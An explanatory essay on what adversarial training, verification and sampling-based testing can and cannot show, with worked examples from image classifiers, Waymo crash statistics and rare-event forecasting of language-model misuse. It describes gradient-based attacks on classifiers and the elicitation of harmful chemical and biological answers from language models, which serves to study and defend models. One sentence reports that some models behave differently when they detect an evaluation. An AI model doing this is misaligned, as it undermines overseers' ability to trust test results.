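# The limits of adversarial training for AI systems whose behaviour is not known across all inputs

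## Input spaces, adversarial training and what counts as a guarantee

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning model less prone to failure. A person or an algorithm searches for inputs on which the model gives a wrong output, and the developers then train the model on those inputs paired with the correct outputs. Developers use it on image classifiers, game-playing programs and language models that read email or browse the web for their users. It can greatly lower the failure rate on inputs like those the search found. It is harder to say what it establishes about the rest of the input space (the set of all inputs a system could receive).

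A trained model is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of a picture, and returns an output, such as the label "cat". In conventional software, a programmer writes the rule that connects the two. In machine learning, the programmer supplies a general formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training algorithm adjusts them until the formula gives the right outputs on a collection of examples. The formula also returns an output for every other input, although nobody has written a rule for those inputs. The output is often right. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a network trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs, which will probably manage colour pictures too. If its training included no fish, however, it will label a fish "cat" or "dog".

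### How much of an input space anyone can try

Some systems have input grids small enough to check point by point. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) worked with prototype neural networks that advise pilots on how to avoid a collision. One subsystem of the horizontal version takes three numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and its relative heading. The designers chose 32, 41 and 41 values for these inputs, which gives 53,792 combinations, and a computer can run the network on all of them. The vertical version has 4,053,465 combinations in each of nine subsystems, which a computer can also check. But the distance between two aircraft varies continuously, so even a complete sweep of the grid leaves the values between its points unchecked.

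Even for small colour pictures, there are too many possible inputs to test them all. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible levels, so there are 256^3072, or about 10^7398, possible pictures. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model takes as input) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5000 possible versions. A machine that had tested a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36 by now.

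Almost all of those pictures are coloured static that no camera will ever produce, but even without them there are too many to check. A person hardly notices if each of the 3,072 values in a photograph changes by at most 8 levels out of 255. Each value then has up to 17 options, so a single photograph has up to 17^3072, or about 10^3780, near-copies.

### Adversarial examples

A classifier that labels a photograph correctly can mislabel a near-copy that looks the same. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used numerical optimisation to approximate the smallest change to a picture that would make a network return a chosen wrong label. They found a change that worked for every sample and every network they studied, usually one too small to see, and called the altered pictures adversarial examples.

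Szegedy and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on handwritten digits, with pixel intensities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors, but changes selected by optimisation, with an average size of only 0.065, caused an error on every image. A tester who sampled noisy digits at random would have reported a perfect score. The researchers described the failures as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an example seldom hits.

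Researchers in computer security found the same weakness at about the same time. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) evaded detectors of malicious PDF files. They suggested that such evasion is possible because training penalises errors on the data, so hardly anything constrains the classifier's score where there is almost no data.

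A second reason is arithmetical and comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. Moving every input by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the score increases it by εmn. With 3,072 inputs and ε at 8/255, that is about 96 times the average weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and, if the weights are similar in size, typically shift the score by less than twice the average weight. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* (Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin) points out that smooth functions respond almost linearly to small changes, so the argument partly applies to them.

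Goodfellow and colleagues also made adversarial training fast enough to be practical. Their network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples that one fast method produced. After training on such examples, a network of the same kind misclassified 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, so the gain came from searching for adversarial examples rather than from adding variety to the data.

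An attacker who optimises in this way needs the model's weights, or something close to them. Biggio and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows the type of classifier but has neither its weights nor its training data. This attacker collects similar data, labels it by querying the target, trains a substitute model and attacks the substitute. Security researchers call an attack without access to the weights a "black-box" attack. Elsewhere in the field, a black box is a system whose outputs people can observe but whose inner workings they do not understand. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, uses the term in both senses, which are easy to confuse. An open model can be a black box in the second sense only, because anyone can download its weights, but having them is far from enough to understand it. "Query access only" is a clearer name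 for the attacker's limitation, and leaves "black box" for systems whose inner workings nobody understands.

### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\,\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Bigr],\qquad (x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}$$

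Here θ is the model's weights, x is an input and y is its correct label. 𝒟 is the distribution from which natural examples come, and 𝔼 is the average over that distribution. δ is a change to the input, and 𝒮 is the perturbation set, which contains the changes that the designers assume an attacker can make, such as altering each pixel by at most 8/255. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from y. Reading the formula from the inside out, we find the allowed change that causes the highest loss on each example, average those losses over all examples, and choose the weights that make the average as small as possible.

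In practice, for each batch of examples, the training program searches for a damaging change to each example, usually by following the slope of the loss uphill, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered examples. It has to search again for every batch because changes that did damage before may no longer do so once the weights have changed.

The formula guarantees that no change in 𝒮 can fool the model on a given example if the inner maximum there is small enough. But the program never has the inner maximum. It only has the best change its search found, and the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images and found peaks of very similar height. This is decent evidence that other searches of the same type will not do much better, but they acknowledged that it does not rule out an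 isolated peak that is much higher.

Even an exact search would leave two other restrictions in place. The developers know the distribution 𝒟 only through a finite sample, and the set 𝒮 leaves out everything an attacker might do beyond small changes. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) treats the search near known examples as a proxy for the real goal of finding the highest loss over the entire input space.

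### Lower bounds, upper bounds and the gap

An attack delivers one altered input and the loss at that input. The largest loss in the perturbation set must be at least that high, so an attack gives a lower bound on it. A verifier is an algorithm that works on the whole set at once, for instance by passing ranges of values through the network in place of single inputs, and it delivers a number that the loss cannot exceed anywhere in the set. That is an upper bound. Writing δ′ for the change that the attack found and U for the verifier's number:

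$$L(\theta,\ x+\delta',\ y)\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\ \le\ U$$

If the attack produces a wrong label, the model fails on this example. If U is low enough to exclude a wrong label, the model makes no errors within the set. If the attack fails and U is too high to exclude a wrong label, we don't know whether the model makes an error somewhere in the set.

For a weighted sum the two bounds meet, because the worst change is the one that Goodfellow and colleagues described, which has an exact formula. For neural networks the exact maximum is much harder to compute, because the running time of exact verifiers can grow exponentially with the size of the network. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, measured how wide the gap can be on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour pictures in ten classes, with changes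 of up to 8/255 per pixel. The paper compared a network given ordinary adversarial training with one that was trained with upper bounds in its loss and the adversarially trained network as a guide. Clean accuracy is the share of pictures that a network labels correctly with no attack, robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack, and certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proved that no allowed change alters the correct label.

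| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| With upper bounds | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

De Palma computed the certified figures on only the first 500 test pictures, with at most ten minutes of computing per picture, so the columns are not perfectly comparable, but the contrast is too large for that to matter. On about four pictures in ten, the attacks failed against the adversarially trained network and the verifier proved nothing. Those pictures may be safe, since a zero in the last column shows a lack of proof and is not evidence of hidden failures. The other network leaves only about one picture in a hundred undecided, but its clean accuracy is 23 percentage points lower.

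Adversarial training normally minimises the lower bound on worst-case loss, and *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) explains why that is risky. Training can reduce the measured loss by making the model more robust, but also by making the loss bend so sharply around the training examples that the attack misses damaging inputs that still exist. Several early defences had this flaw, and stronger attacks broke them. Minimising an upper bound is safer, because a loose bound makes the model look worse than it is, and the optimiser moves away from it. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a small network for handwritten digits in this way. The guarantee was weak, but it covered attacks not yet invented. The network had 4.2% error on clean digits and a certificate that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could push the error above 35%.

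### Three kinds of claim

In 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot drew the same contrast in software engineering terms in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*. Testing means running a system under several conditions and watching for defects. Verification means giving strong reasons to believe that the system will behave correctly across a wide variety of conditions, including ones nobody has tested. A tester who has found n inputs that cause failure knows that at least n such inputs exist, but anyone vouching for the system's security wants to know that there are at most n. Between a test result and a proof lies statistical evidence, which can support three different claims that people regularly confuse.

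When a search finds no failure, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was. Goodfellow and Papernot warned that a model that withstands a fast attack may still fail against a slower, more thorough one.

A claim that failures are rare applies to a stated distribution of inputs. Testers draw a sample, count the failures and calculate a rate with a margin of error. The rate holds as long as the inputs in use come from the same distribution, and an attacker has good reason to choose inputs that do not. Szegedy and colleagues' digit network made no errors under mild random noise but got every input wrong under smaller, deliberately chosen changes. The distribution can also shift without an attacker. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and behave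 differently in each, so their failure rates in evaluation may not apply to real use at all.

Only a proof or a complete check can support the claim that no failure is possible in a stated region of the input space. The claim needs a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do for every input in the region. The Singapore AI Safety Institute, in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), describes verification as "assessing if the system works as specified". A proof doesn't cover anything the specification omits. For example, a certificate for 500 pictures and their near-copies doesn't cover other pictures, and Goodfellow and Papernot saw no way to list in advance all the natural inputs around which a classifier should be stable.

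None of these claims requires knowing how the model arrives at its outputs. An engineering safety measure makes failure less likely or less harmful, and tests or proofs can show that it works while the model remains a black box. Understanding a model means knowing its inner mechanism well enough to explain its outputs and predict them on untried inputs. Researchers disagree about how far safety depends on such understanding.

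## Automated driving: what testing by sampling can show

Nobody can list every traffic situation, so developers of automated cars rely heavily on samples of driving. Simple arithmetic limits how much such a sample can show, whatever technology the car uses.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The probability that n trials in a row succeed is then (1 − p)^n. After n successes, a tester wants to know how high p could still plausibly be. By convention, the tester rules out every value of p that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is:

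$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The 95% means that a tester who always follows this procedure will set the bound too low at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular system's failure rate is below the bound, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the trials. One failure in n trials raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

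*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, treats each mile of driving as a trial. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives n = 275 million, so an automated fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

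Measuring the rate takes much longer than bounding it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that to estimate a fatality rate of this size to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A safer car would take even longer to measure because deaths would be rarer. Injuries require fewer miles because they are more common. Under the 3/n rule, bounding the injury rate at the human level of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles takes about 4 million miles without an injury, which the hundred cars could cover in a little over two months.

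Some safety-critical software has to meet a much stricter target. Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, wrote in 1993 about how hard it is to show by testing that software fails less often than about once in a billion hours. Under the rule, showing this takes three billion hours without a failure, which is 342,000 years for one copy of the system or 342 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

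### The record of a driverless fleet

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It takes its crash counts from the reports that US regulators require and compares them with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered the first 56.7 million miles.

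| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The first row is based on about 183 Waymo crashes, enough for a fairly narrow 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. Waymo's percentages imply that the last row is based on only about 3 serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The standard 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the true rate could be between about 0.002 and 0.03 per million miles. Even the top of that range is less than a sixth of the human rate.

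In three cities Waymo had no serious crash at all, and it lists a 100% reduction for each. The 3/n rule separates them:

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Upper bound 3/n, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

On this measure, the cars are clearly safer than human drivers in Los Angeles, and the result in Austin is borderline. The Atlanta record does not rule out that the cars are worse, because a fleet with exactly the human rate would have averaged 1.9 serious crashes over that distance and would have had none about 15% of the time.

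*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, found a similar overall result from a smaller sample. Robotaxi companies had to report tiny scrapes that human drivers seldom report to the police, so raw counts are hard to compare. The researchers therefore read the written description of each incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 such Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (a ratio of 0.32, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with a known nonfatal injury, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32). The judgements were subjective and Waymo supplied the mileage figures, but errors in either would have to be very large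 to eliminate the difference.

The result is much less certain for particular kinds of crash. Three crashes with cyclists gave a ratio of 1.19, with an interval from 0.38 to 3.69, so the cars could be much better or much worse than human drivers around cyclists.

Part of the gap in injuries exists because an empty car has nobody to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 cars had no occupants, and Hubbard (2026) reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by about as much as crashes with an injury. This is a good reply, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in injuries comes from empty cars.

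All this is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer crashes and fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate, but it is not enough to support a claim about deaths. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in their 50 million miles, but human drivers in the same areas were in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would have 1.1 fatal crashes on average, and would have none a third of the time.

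Waymo's newer total of 271.3 million miles is very close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure applies to a fleet with no deaths. They also took the human fatality rate from all American roads, including the freeways that Waymo's comparison leaves out. Waymo does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant fatality rate, so it gives no separate one and counts deaths together with serious injuries.

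Beating the average driver is also a modest standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues warn that a crash rate below that average does not by itself make a car "safe".

### When the conditions of use change

A failure rate belongs to a system and its surroundings together. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define it as a sum over the whole input space:

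$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}[N(x)\neq f(x)]\cdot O_p(x)$$

Here N(x) is the system's output on input x and f(x) is the correct output, so the bracket is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. O_p(x) is the probability that x comes up in use, and engineers call this distribution the operational profile. The 3/n rule bounds this sum if the test inputs come from that profile.

The same software faces a different profile in a new city. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to launch, and Quartz (2026) reports a similar caution from analysts, because the cars are restricted to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Weather changes the profile too. None of Waymo's five cities gets appreciable snow, so for driving in snow n is close to zero and the rule gives no bound. If snow covered the road for 1% of the miles in a new city,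 and the cars had injury crashes there a hundred times as often as elsewhere, their overall injury rate would roughly double, and no amount of driving in Phoenix would have revealed the problem. An attacker is the extreme case, because an attacker who finds one failing input can present it every time, which makes the failure rate in use 100%.

The rule also requires p to stay the same for all n trials, but developers keep updating their software. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few for each. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the whole programme's effect, but it does not establish the latest release's failure rate. Quartz put Waymo's total at just over 220 million miles in March 2026, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, Waymo would have to leave a release unchanged for about 16 months to complete 275 million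 miles with it. Waymo approves each release through a separate safety process, in which engineers judge the new version against set criteria. The argument that old miles still count for new software depends on that judgement.

It is also doubtful that the trials are independent. *Science of Safe AI* observes that one bad driver does less harm than a fleet of cars that share a fault in their decision-making. If a burst water main closes a street and fifty cars with the same software all mishandle the closure, testers have learned about one situation, so counting fifty separate trials would overstate how much they know.

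Finally, someone has to recognise each failure for it to be counted. To match police records, Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, even when the car allegedly contributed. If a robotaxi braked oddly and caused two other cars to collide, the collision would be missing from the table. Waymo needs a police report to class an injury as serious, and it marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get one in time. The human figures also have gaps, because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo corrects for this in its figures for all injuries but not in those for serious injuries, so the serious-injury benchmark probably makes human drivers look somewhat better than they are.

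### Ways round the sample size

Driving billions of test miles would take too long, so developers look for evidence that accumulates faster, but each method of getting it relies on an assumption in place of some of those miles.

Simulation can produce dangerous situations as often as testers want. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results apply to real roads only if the simulator reproduces what the sensors would have picked up and how the other people would have reacted. The sample was also limited to crashes that human drivers had, so it could not include crashes that only an automated driver would cause.

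Near-misses and minor crashes are far more common than deaths, so a modest sample measures their rate well. Inferring a death rate from them requires assuming a fixed ratio between minor and severe events, usually the ratio for human drivers. Waymo's figures show that this assumption can fail. In the human benchmark, about 6% of injury crashes are serious or fatal. That ratio would predict about ten such crashes among Waymo's 183 injury crashes, but there were about three. The ratio overestimated severe crashes here, but it would underestimate them for a system with few minor crashes and a high share of severe ones. Waymo similarly warns that a technology that caused deaths but few serious injuries would look much safer than it was to anyone who counted only the injuries.

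Testers can also divide driving into scenarios, such as an unprotected left turn or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and test each many times. They then weight each scenario's failure rate by how often the scenario comes up in use. Rare scenarios get as many tests as common ones, which greatly reduces the testing needed. But the testers have to know the weights, and the list of scenarios has to be complete. A forgotten scenario that came up once in a million miles and always ended in an injury would add one injury crash per million miles, which is more than Waymo's entire rate of 0.67.

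A coverage measure is meant to quantify how complete a set of tests is. In conventional software, testers can calculate the share of the program's statements that ran during the tests, and any statement that never ran is untested. Researchers have adapted this idea to neural networks, for instance by counting how many of the network's units the tests activated. Bensalem and colleagues object that a network's units lack the clear meaning that a program's variables have, so high coverage may be unrelated to the property testers care about. They also note that engineers can sometimes argue from the design of conventional software that it might be free of faults, which adds to the evidence from tests. They consider that argument implausible for machine-learning models, because failures in them are so easy to find.

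### Extrapolating from the tail

Companies that test language models have the same problem on a larger scale. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that an evaluation typically contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 harmless answers are still consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, or three million harmful answers in every billion.

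Jones and colleagues' method gets more information from each query. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a query it refuses at first may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. They call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and they aim to forecast the highest one among many more queries than the testers have tried.

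The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). If the tail of the scores has a common shape called Gumbel, the highest score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it. When the highest probability is written as a power of ten, its exponent shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^-8 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^-4. The exponent has halved, so the forecast is 10^-2 for the worst in 10,000 and 10^-1 for the worst in 100,000. A behaviour that hardly ever appears in the test would then be quite likely to appear in use.

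To check the forecasts, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, seeking instructions for making it. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, for four models. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the tail.

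For the worst query, 72% of the tail forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the actual value. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts are useful as warnings, since a developer who sees a steep line can fix the model before release, but they provide much weaker reassurance because a third of them are too low, some probably by a wide margin.

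The method also needs accurate values for very small probabilities, and getting them by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this by calculating the probability of one specific harmful text or keyword directly from the model, which takes little compute but only approximates the chance of a useful harmful answer. Newer methods make the sampling itself more efficient. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 10^-5 and 10^-9, for which plain sampling is not feasible, and breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a score measures how close an output is to the harmful one, a probability of 10^-9 can be split into nine successive steps of one in ten, each of which can be measured with a small sample. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*,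 Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start from the model's ordinary outputs and use its internal activity to shift sampling towards half-finished texts that look likely to end in the rare event. Both approaches need a signal that rises before the failure occurs, and without one they concentrate the sampling in the wrong places.

Jones and colleagues also assumed that the queries in the evaluation and the queries in use come from the same distribution, and they simulated attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers. Under these conditions, the line through the ten highest scores can reveal a failure that becomes gradually more likely as queries get worse. But if a model misbehaves only when a query contains one particular phrase, and no query in the sample contains anything close to that phrase, the line will not reveal the problem because the ten highest scores are unaffected by it.

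## Image classifiers: a decade of adversarial training

Random sampling rarely finds rare failures, but anyone with a model's weights can calculate how to change an input to make the output worse. Researchers have studied this kind of search most thoroughly on image classifiers, and have trained classifiers against it for more than a decade. The standard form of both the search and the training comes from Mądry and colleagues.

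### Projected gradient descent

The search is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. It looks for the highest loss in the perturbation set around one picture by repeating a single update:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\bigl(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\bigr)$$

Here x^t is the altered picture after t steps. The gradient ∇ₓL measures how fast the loss rises as each of the picture's values increases. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest allowed value.

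On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues allowed each value to change by up to 8 levels out of 255 and took seven steps of 2 levels. A value of 120, for example, can move between 112 and 128. The attack starts at a random point in that range, say 125. If the gradient is positive, the first step takes the value to 127. If it is still positive, the second step takes it to 129, and the projection brings it back to 128. By then the other 3,071 values have moved too, so the gradient may have turned negative. If it has, the third step takes the value down to 126. Values near the end of the scale have less room. An original value of 3 can only move between 0 and 11, because no pixel can be darker than 0.

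Using only the gradient's sign makes sense because the budget limits each value separately, so even a value with a small gradient can change by the full amount without reducing how much the others can change. The attack takes small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one because a network's loss is nonlinear. If the loss were a weighted sum of the values, one step to the edge of the allowed range would be enough.

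In adversarial training, the program runs these seven steps on every picture in a batch. It then treats the altered pictures as fixed while it adjusts the weights, although changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the program finds the exact worst case. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on adversarial examples fall steadily. Ten attack steps are now common, and Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that each training iteration then takes nine times as much computing as an ordinary one.

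Mądry and colleagues' network labelled 95.2% of unaltered test pictures correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. These robust figures are upper limits, since a better search might find more failures. Networks trained against the one-step attack at this budget learned to handle the narrow set of changes it produces and had no robustness to PGD.

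### How weak defences passed their tests

PGD follows a model's gradient to find adversarial examples, so a defence can make PGD fail by making the gradient misleading, without removing any adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference, ICLR 2018, whose designers claimed that they worked even against attackers with full access to the weights. Seven of the nine relied on misleading gradients, and new attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partially.

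The gradients went wrong in several ways. Some defences rounded every pixel value to one of a few levels before classification. A tiny change to the input usually left the rounded value the same, so the gradient was zero and PGD stayed where it started. Athalye and colleagues ran such defences unchanged to calculate the output, but calculated the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unaltered. Because the processed picture resembles the original, this approximate gradient was good enough to guide the attack. Other defences transformed the picture at random, which made the gradient from any single run unreliable, so the attackers averaged it over many runs. Others first put the picture through a long optimisation loop, and over so many stages the gradient shrank to nothing or exploded. The attackers rewrote the search in terms of other variables to avoid calculating a gradient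 through the loop.

Against these attacks, four of the seven defences had an accuracy of 0%, and the others had 5%, 9% and 55%. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training method, which did not contradict the original claims.

They also listed warning signs that a search is failing. An attack that can only query the model should not beat one that has its weights, and a single-step attack should not beat one that takes many steps. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where PGD finds none. If the attacker may change the picture without limit, accuracy should fall to zero, or at least to the level of random guessing, since the attacker could turn every picture into the same grey square.

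Checks like these depend on the diligence of the people who run them, and those people are usually the defence's own designers. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore built a test with nothing to adjust. They traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and others to the usual loss function. If a designer multiplies all of a network's scores by 1,000, every label stays the same, but the computer rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1 and the gradient to exactly 0. Their test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks:

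- PGD on the usual loss, with steps that shrink automatically when progress stalls
- the same search on a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled
- a search for the smallest change that alters the label
- a random search that needs query access only

A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models that had no random component. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One network's accuracy was 79.67% under the first of AutoAttack's four attacks and 40.22% under all four. Another fell from a reported 31.4% to zero. A published version of Mądry and colleagues' network lost only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

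AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in a 2020 paper of the same name and that grew to more than 120 models. A common test makes it much harder to pass off a broken defence as a good one, but AutoAttack is still a search, so it gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy. *Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) describes a subtler failure than those Athalye and colleagues found. According to Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026), this failure occurs when one part of the loss dominates the gradient and misdirects the search, and an attack that corrects for it did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Talluri also reviews defences that use an image generator to clean up each picture before classification. Their apparent robustness collapsed once attackers calculated the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness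 properly.

Methods of searching for adversarial examples were still improving in late 2026. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) presents an attack that changes only a few pixels but can change each of them by a large amount. In tests on CIFAR-10 models, it succeeded in 455 cases that the standard ensemble of such attacks missed, and failed in 263 where the ensemble succeeded. An evaluator who ran only the new attack or only the ensemble would have missed hundreds of the models' failures.

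### The record and its price

Under AutoAttack, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 44% for Mądry and colleagues' network to about 60% for a 2019 network that trained on additional data. It reached 71% in 2023, and Bartoldson and colleagues raised it to 73.71% in April 2024. Two months later, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, reached 75.28% by adding an operation to a trained network. The operation replaces any internal value close to its usual average with that average. They reasoned that small fluctuations around the average carry little information about the label but that an attacker can exploit them.

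No gradient passes through the flattened region, so part of this gain could be the kind of false robustness that Athalye and colleagues exposed. AutoAttack's random search does not need a gradient, which limits the risk, and the gain is only 1.57 points.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 RobustBench models with that of ordinary classifiers. The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so by July 2026 the record had stood for two years. The table gives the most robust model for each dataset and the average loss in clean accuracy across all the robust models. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes.

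| Dataset and budget | Most robust model: clean accuracy | Most robust model: robust accuracy | Average gap to an ordinary model of matched architecture (points) | Average gap to the best ordinary model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, total change of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
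| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The matched gap is an estimate of how much accuracy adversarial training itself removes. The gap to the best ordinary model is the accuracy lost by choosing a robust classifier over the most accurate one available, and it also reflects the weaker architectures that robustness researchers tend to use. For 94 of 184 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the same architecture after ordinary training and used a related architecture instead. With exact matches only, the average gap on CIFAR-100 is 14.0 points instead of 17.5, while the gaps on CIFAR-10 are slightly larger than in the table.

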